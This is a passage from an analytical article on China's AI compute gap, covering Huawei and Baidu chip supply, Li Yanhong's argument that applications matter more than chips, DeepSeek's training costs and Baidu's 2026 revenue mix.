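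| Memory bandwidth, in terabytes a second | 4 (Ascend 950DT) | 8 (B300) |
| Chips produced in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Compute produced in 2026, in H100 equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Chips in one tightly connected system | 384 (CloudMatrix 384) | 72 (NVL72) |

These figures are estimates and specifications on paper, and they leave out Kunlun and other Chinese chips. Huawei's main strength, shown in the last row, is connecting large numbers of weaker chips. Even so, Epoch expects the gap in speed per chip to grow to about 17.5 times in 2027, as Nvidia's next designs arrive.

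Individual data centres differ almost as widely. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite photographs to study Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. They counted the cooling units on the roofs and used the units' capacity to infer how much power the computers inside could draw. They then used Huawei's sales over time to estimate which chips would fill the buildings. They estimated that about 113,000 Ascend chips were in operation, equivalent in compute to 81,000 H100s. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much compute.

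The method is indirect and the estimate is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents. Even the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2. Li's "few years" is a fair description of the chips, but a listener who heard only that would underestimate how much more compute American companies can bring to a single project.

Chinese companies have narrowed the difference by renting computing power from foreign cloud services. These services will give them access to the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026, according to an October report by ServerNews, which cites the South China Morning Post. That is more than Epoch estimates Huawei will produce in total this year. The ServerNews report also forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027, but it appeared before the new US rule on remote access took effect.

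### Chip supply at the end of 2026

Nearly three years after Li's first forecast, the problem had become a shortage of chips. In August 2026 Dou Shen told investors that the supply of AI chips in China would "likely remain limited for some time", ServerNews reports. He was explaining why he was confident about Kunlunxin's sales, but he was also admitting that domestic production had not filled the gap. The shortage also affected Huawei, which in September shelved plans to sell AI chips abroad because demand in China exceeded what it could supply, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

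Baidu's customers also seem to expect compute to be scarce. Caixin reports that the company's three largest GPU rental clients all signed multi-year contracts when they renewed in 2026, and that one new contract is six times as long as the old one. Customers have less reason to commit for that long when they can easily find compute elsewhere.

Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone, its output of compute could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Other Chinese chip designers that need this memory probably face the same shortage.

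Baidu supplies its own Kunlun chips and has delivered more than 30 Kunlun clusters, according to DoNews' *百度做AI，是“赶晚集”还是长期主义？* (2026). The next chip, the M100, is built for large-scale inference. Baidu announced in November 2025 that the M100 would launch in early 2026. At Baidu World on 12 November 2026, Li said it was already on the market, Beijing Business Today reports. In its quarterly results four days later, Baidu said only that it expected the chip to be ready for mass production by the end of the year, according to 东方财富网's *百度第三季度GPU云收入增长191%，昆仑芯M100预计年底前具备量产条件* (2026).

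Both statements can be true if Kunlunxin has sold early units in small numbers. The results are the better guide to when the M100 will relieve the shortage, and they mean the chip will add little supply before 2027. Li said a more powerful model, the M300, would follow in 2027, and a chip with a new architecture in 2028.

Whether Baidu can keep to these dates depends partly on the outside company that manufactures the chips. Samsung announced in 2019 that it would manufacture the first Kunlun chip. It is less clear who makes the P800 or who will make the M100. A foreign factory would have to satisfy US rules that tightened again in November 2026. SMIC would be less exposed to US restrictions, but its most advanced process fits about half as many transistors per square millimetre as TSMC's, and Kunlunxin would have to compete with Huawei for its capacity.

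At Baidu World, Li also presented the Token Exchange, an online marketplace where businesses and individuals buy access to AI models and pay by the token. He said demand for models had created many resellers who took no responsibility for the quality of the models or the reliability of the service. Xinhua reports that the same model was sold at different prices by all sorts of sources, and buyers were afraid to use it. The exchange could also ease a shortage slightly by directing customers to suppliers with spare capacity, though Li did not give that as his reason for it.

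The exchange checks that a supplier is running the model it advertises. It compares the model's outputs with a known "fingerprint", tests its abilities and speed, makes spot checks later and gives each supplier a credit rating. After a month it had more than 100 listings and handled over 50 million requests and 700 billion tokens a day. Those requests still have to run on chips that someone else supplies.

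## Li's argument that applications matter more than chips

Li told TIME in November 2025 that China's lag in chips "will not prevent us from developing very valuable applications", Campbell reports. He has not set out his reasons in one place, but his statements since 2023 suggest an argument. He holds that having more compute does not by itself put anyone in the lead, and that developers who are short of chips learn to make models that are cheap to run. He also expects most of the value in AI to come from applications, and thinks China has an unusually large number of problems to apply AI to. If he is right, China can do well from AI with chips that are a few years old.

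This conclusion is fairly modest. China could build many valuable applications while American companies kept the best models.

### Can China buy its way to enough compute?

In his speech to staff on 4 May 2023, Li said he had seen a figure putting the United States' share of the world's compute at 34% and China's at 33%. He said compute could not guarantee a lead in general AI, because a company can buy compute but has to build its own ability to innovate, according to the transcript that Tencent carried. Earlier in the speech he told a story that fits this point, though he was answering bloggers who said Baidu had lost the chance to make ChatGPT first by negotiating poorly. In 2013 Baidu had bid for a team of the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students. Google won by paying over $40 million more, Li said, but it did not make ChatGPT. One of the students, Ilya Sutskever, left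 Google to help found OpenAI.

Li did not name the source of his figure, but the same shares appear in the *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2022) by CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry. For each of the previous six years, CAICT multiplied the number of servers shipped by their average speed, separately for ordinary and AI servers, then added supercomputers. The results for 2021 are in exaflops (billions of billions of calculations a second).

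| Type of compute | World total, exaflops | US share | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary servers | 369 | 37% | 26% |
| AI servers | 232 | 28% | 45% |
| Supercomputers | 14 | 48% | 18% |
| All | 615 | 34% | 33% |

Li could have made a bolder claim using CAICT's figures, which put China well ahead on AI servers, but they are weak evidence of who can train the best models. They predate the first export controls and are based on manufacturers' shipments. CAICT calculates 202 exaflops for China from shipments, but gives only 140 for the country's data centres and other computing infrastructure. A national total is also a poor measure of training capacity, because training needs thousands of well-connected chips working on one job. Some Chinese-branded servers may also run on American chips.

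Li was right that compute does not guarantee a lead. His claim that innovation, unlike compute, has to be built rather than bought is weaker, because export controls are meant to stop Chinese companies from buying the best chips. When he spoke, Nvidia could still sell China the slowed-down H800, but Washington blocked those sales five months later, and China then had to build the chips it could not buy. New methods for building models are easier to obtain than those chips, because many developers publish theirs.

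Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in July 2024 that money had never been his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", according to the translated interview in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. Liang agreed with Li that more investment does not mean more innovation, but they differed on whether money could solve the problem of compute. Li called compute critical in his September 2024 talk to staff.

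The 2023 speech also suited Baidu's cloud business. Li predicted that customers would choose a cloud provider for its framework and models, not just its compute, and Baidu offered both. The evidence for this prediction is mixed so far. Yicai reports that revenue from outside customers who use models on Baidu's Qianfan platform rose 1,159% in the third quarter of 2026, though probably from a small base. But plain GPU rental has also grown very quickly, so many customers still come for the compute.

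### Does scarcity make Chinese models efficient?

Li told TIME that China was "way ahead" on the cost of inference and could make models that cost a tenth or a hundredth as much to run as American ones. He attributed this to China's shortage of advanced chips, weaker buying power and tougher competition. He did not name the models he was comparing.

Prices from 2024 give him some support. DeepSeek's V2 model cost 1 yuan per million tokens that May, about a seventieth as much as OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, according to ChinaTalk, which is within Li's range. But V2 cost about a seventh as much as Meta's open-weight Llama 3 70B, so the saving depends heavily on which American model is used for comparison.

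Two design choices, both of which American developers can also use, account for much of V2's low cost. The first is a "mixture of experts", which divides a model into many parts and uses only a few of them for each token. Ernie 5.5 Flash also works this way, and needs roughly a twentieth of the arithmetic of a same-sized model that uses every parameter. The second compresses the intermediate results that a model normally stores for every earlier token to avoid recalculating them. DeepSeek's method shrinks these results to between 5% and 13% of their usual size, which saves memory and lets a chip serve more users at once.

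Prices are also a poor guide to costs. DeepSeek calculated in February 2025 that its R1 model earned $562,027 on an average day at a profit margin of 545%, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. That implies daily costs of about $87,000, so customers were paying more than six times what the service cost to run. But when Baidu and other large companies cut prices after V2 came out, Liang thought they were selling at a loss. A tenfold difference in price could therefore come partly or even mostly from profit margins. Li's "one-tenth" is plausible for some pairs of models, but a hundredfold saving at equal quality would need much better evidence.

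If Liang was right, scarcity had not made Chinese developers efficient at training by July 2024. He estimated that even the best of them needed four times as much compute as the world's leaders for the same result. Weaker model designs and training methods doubled the compute they needed, and learning less from the same data doubled it again. By 2026 Liang seems to have become more optimistic. In The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, an unofficial text he has not confirmed, he says China may have a structural advantage on cost because American developers don't have to economise and so never learn how. This is close to Li's explanation.

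#### DeepSeek's $6 million model

TIME's interviewer asked Li how DeepSeek could create its V3 model for $6 million when Meta had spent billions on AI. The two amounts measure different things. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) counts 2.788 million hours of H800 chip time and assumes a rental price of $2 an hour, for a total of $5.576 million. The main training run, on 14.8 trillion tokens, took 2.664 million of those hours. DeepSeek used another 119,000 to train the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for final adjustments to its behaviour. The $5.576 million excludes salaries, data and earlier experiments, which are all part of what a company like Meta spends on AI.

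A fairer comparison is with a single American training run. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU hours on the more powerful H100 and performed about as well as V3 or worse. At $2 an hour, that run would have cost about $62 million, or 11 times as much as V3. This is good evidence that DeepSeek trained efficiently, though Meta may not have been the most efficient American developer.

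DeepSeek's figure is also believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to estimate that a model of V3's design should need about 2.5 million chip hours. DeepSeek therefore used known methods well, and V3 still followed the usual relationship between compute and model size.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, but the analyst Dylan Patel's best guess was that it had access to more than 50,000 Nvidia chips of the same generation, ChinaTalk reports. The low cost of the final run depends on the many trial runs researchers need to find out which methods work.

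#### Why Li still wanted to spend

Li argued for continued investment in Dubai in February 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek's success had unsettled technology investors. He welcomed the rapid fall in inference costs but said "you just cannot stop investing". *Baidu CEO defends heavy AI investments as competition heats up* (Lim, 2025) reports that cloud infrastructure was one of the areas he named. He also told TIME that heavy American spending on cutting-edge models was good for humanity.

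Heavy investment can continue as inference gets cheaper because lower costs encourage people to use AI more. If the compute needed for each answer falls to a tenth but people ask for 20 times as many answers, total demand for compute doubles. Baidu's own use has grown like this. Xinhua reports that the company's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, went from completing 84,000 useful tasks a week in 2025 to over 1 million a week in 2026. Li said in November 2026 that agents had caused an explosion in demand for inference compute, according to Beijing Business Today.

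Efficiency therefore lets China do more with the chips it has, but it won't necessarily end the shortage. Baidu gains from both parts of Li's position, since it sells compute and models that run cheaply on its own chips. The basic economics are sound, but Baidu's commercial interest is a reason to check Li's figures, and he provides few.

### Where the value arises

Li described the AI industry to TIME as a pyramid in which chips bring in most of the value, models perhaps a tenth as much and applications even less. He called this "certainly unhealthy", because applications have to create much more value to pay for the models and chips beneath them.

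Suppose companies spend 100 yuan on chips and earn 10 yuan from the models they run on them. Investors can cover the difference for a while, but eventually users have to pay more or the companies have to buy fewer chips. Li is arguing that money from users must eventually pay for the chips. It doesn't follow that Chinese companies will earn that money, so he needs a separate reason to think that China is well placed.

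Li's reason is that China's many factories and strong need to make goods cheaply give it problems that Americans "don't even know" they need to solve. One of Baidu's industrial customers, for example, uses four robot arms to cut the same piece of metal, so someone has to divide the work between the arms, decide which starts first and keep them from colliding. According to Caixin's sponsored article, a Baidu agent predicts how long each step will take, looks for a better division of the work and checks the arms' paths for collisions. Xinhua reports that the agent's customers come from 25 of China's 41 industrial sectors. That doesn't show how much money they save or whether the US has fewer such problems.

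Li was already making this contrast in May 2024, when he said in Paris that American and European companies were focused on building the most powerful model and Chinese companies on applications, NBC Bay Area reported. He admitted that nobody had yet found a "killer app", and asked what kind of AI app could reach 100 million users. ByteDance's Doubao has since easily passed that number, which supports his belief in Chinese applications but not his belief in Baidu's.

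His view also depends on his doubts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people in every area. In Paris he said it was more than ten years away. By November 2025 he was "not even convinced" that one model could be better than anyone at everything, and said that even someone as smart as Einstein would struggle with a problem they didn't know existed. If he is right, a developer with less compute can do well by choosing a few fields. Otherwise, the developer with the most compute for training may build a model that beats specialised products in their own fields.

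Li has admitted that Baidu probably cannot match what Google and OpenAI spend on training, so he would benefit if the biggest model did not take the whole market. But his argument does not help all of Baidu's businesses, because he plays down the importance of compute, which Baidu now has the most success selling.

### Baidu's revenue as a test

Baidu's third-quarter 2026 results appear to weaken Li's argument. The figures below come from ifeng Finance's *千亿市值互联网巨头，股价跌回五年前* (2026) and exclude the video service iQIYI and some smaller items.

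| Business | Revenue, billion yuan | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| AI cloud infrastructure | 8.2 | +94% |
| AI applications | 2.6 | About the same |
| AI-native marketing (advertising products built on AI) | 2.4 | −15% |
| Older businesses | 9.4 | −24% |

Cloud infrastructure revenue grew by about 4 billion yuan, more than the entire increase in Baidu's AI revenue. AI-native marketing is arguably an application too, but including it makes the result for applications worse, with combined revenue down about 8% from a year earlier.

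However, revenue alone doesn't show how much value Baidu gets from renting out compute, because it first has to buy chips, buildings and electricity. As cloud sales grew and advertising shrank, the gross margin of Baidu's business outside iQIYI fell from 47.3% to 39.4% in a year, ifeng Finance reports. Baidu doesn't publish the cloud unit's profit. Its search engine is an application that has paid for the rest of the company for most of its history, so Li has good reason to believe in the application layer.

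Li also answered the objection in November 2026, saying that selling tokens earns more than selling applications only at this stage and that the order will one day reverse, according to DoNews. He could add that people use the products before they pay much for them. Baidu's document assistant Kuku had 50 million monthly users in September, 杨 reports. Some of the cloud revenue also comes from other companies' applications. Dou Shen, head of Baidu's cloud group, told investors that some customers had moved AI from trials into their main operations and now needed compute regularly, Caixin reports.

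This is a reasonable defence, but Li gave no date for the reversal, so no single quarter can prove him wrong. Several quarters in which application revenue grew faster than cloud infrastructure revenue would be evidence for him, but at Baidu infrastructure revenue is growing faster.

### The warning about a bubble

Li warned of a bubble at the APEC summit because he thought most companies had yet to see significant gains in revenue or profit from AI, AsiaOne reports. A survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries by the consulting firm McKinsey similarly found that 80% thought AI had made them more efficient at work, but only 37% said it had added to their company's profit, according to Caixin.

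Li compares these companies to factories that bought electric motors but kept their old layout. He said at Baidu World that they need to reorganise around AI by breaking down barriers between jobs, recording what experienced staff know and measuring results so that agents can improve on them. He may well be right, but this makes his argument harder to test, because if a customer gets no return from an application, Li can blame how the customer is organised instead of the application.

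Such a bubble would hurt Baidu, because customers whose AI projects fail would rent less compute. Baidu spent 7.3 billion yuan on servers, chips and other equipment in the third quarter, almost three times the cash its operations brought in. Its bank loans had roughly doubled since the end of 2025, to about 51 billion yuan, though it also held 276.6 billion in cash and investments, ifeng Finance reports. Li told investors that the cloud business was earning back Baidu's spending on it faster.

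### Compute as the main limit

Liang disagrees with Li most clearly about what to do first. He said in 2024 that this was a time for new technology, not applications, and that Chinese companies had relied for too long on inventions from elsewhere. Leaked minutes of his 2026 investor meeting suggest that he still thinks so. According to ChinaTalk's account of the minutes, he believes that making products will be trivial once general AI exists. Li doubts that such an AI will ever exist, which explains much of their disagreement about applications.

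In the unofficial transcript, however, Liang says DeepSeek's main gap in the final stage of training is in carefully labelled data, and that neither money nor chips limit how fast it can close that gap. He also says model companies cannot keep most of the industry's profit, which fits Li's view that the value lies elsewhere. Liang's opinions suit his business as well, since DeepSeek makes models and leaves most applications to others.

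Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot maker Unitree, raises a more practical difficulty. China's many factories should be an ideal market for his robots. Yet on the panel with Li in Shenzhen, he said the main obstacle was that the models controlling robots cannot yet handle enough different situations. He also expects a growing number of robots to need far more compute than many people think, Yicai Global reports. Both remarks match the gaps he named in China's models and computing infrastructure. In robotics, at least, China may have plenty of problems to solve and still have to wait for better models and more compute.

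Li had said something similar five days earlier, when he said at Baidu World that AI for robots was about as advanced as driverless cars had been in 2016. In Shenzhen, he also presented Baidu's Token Exchange as a way to help ease computing shortages.
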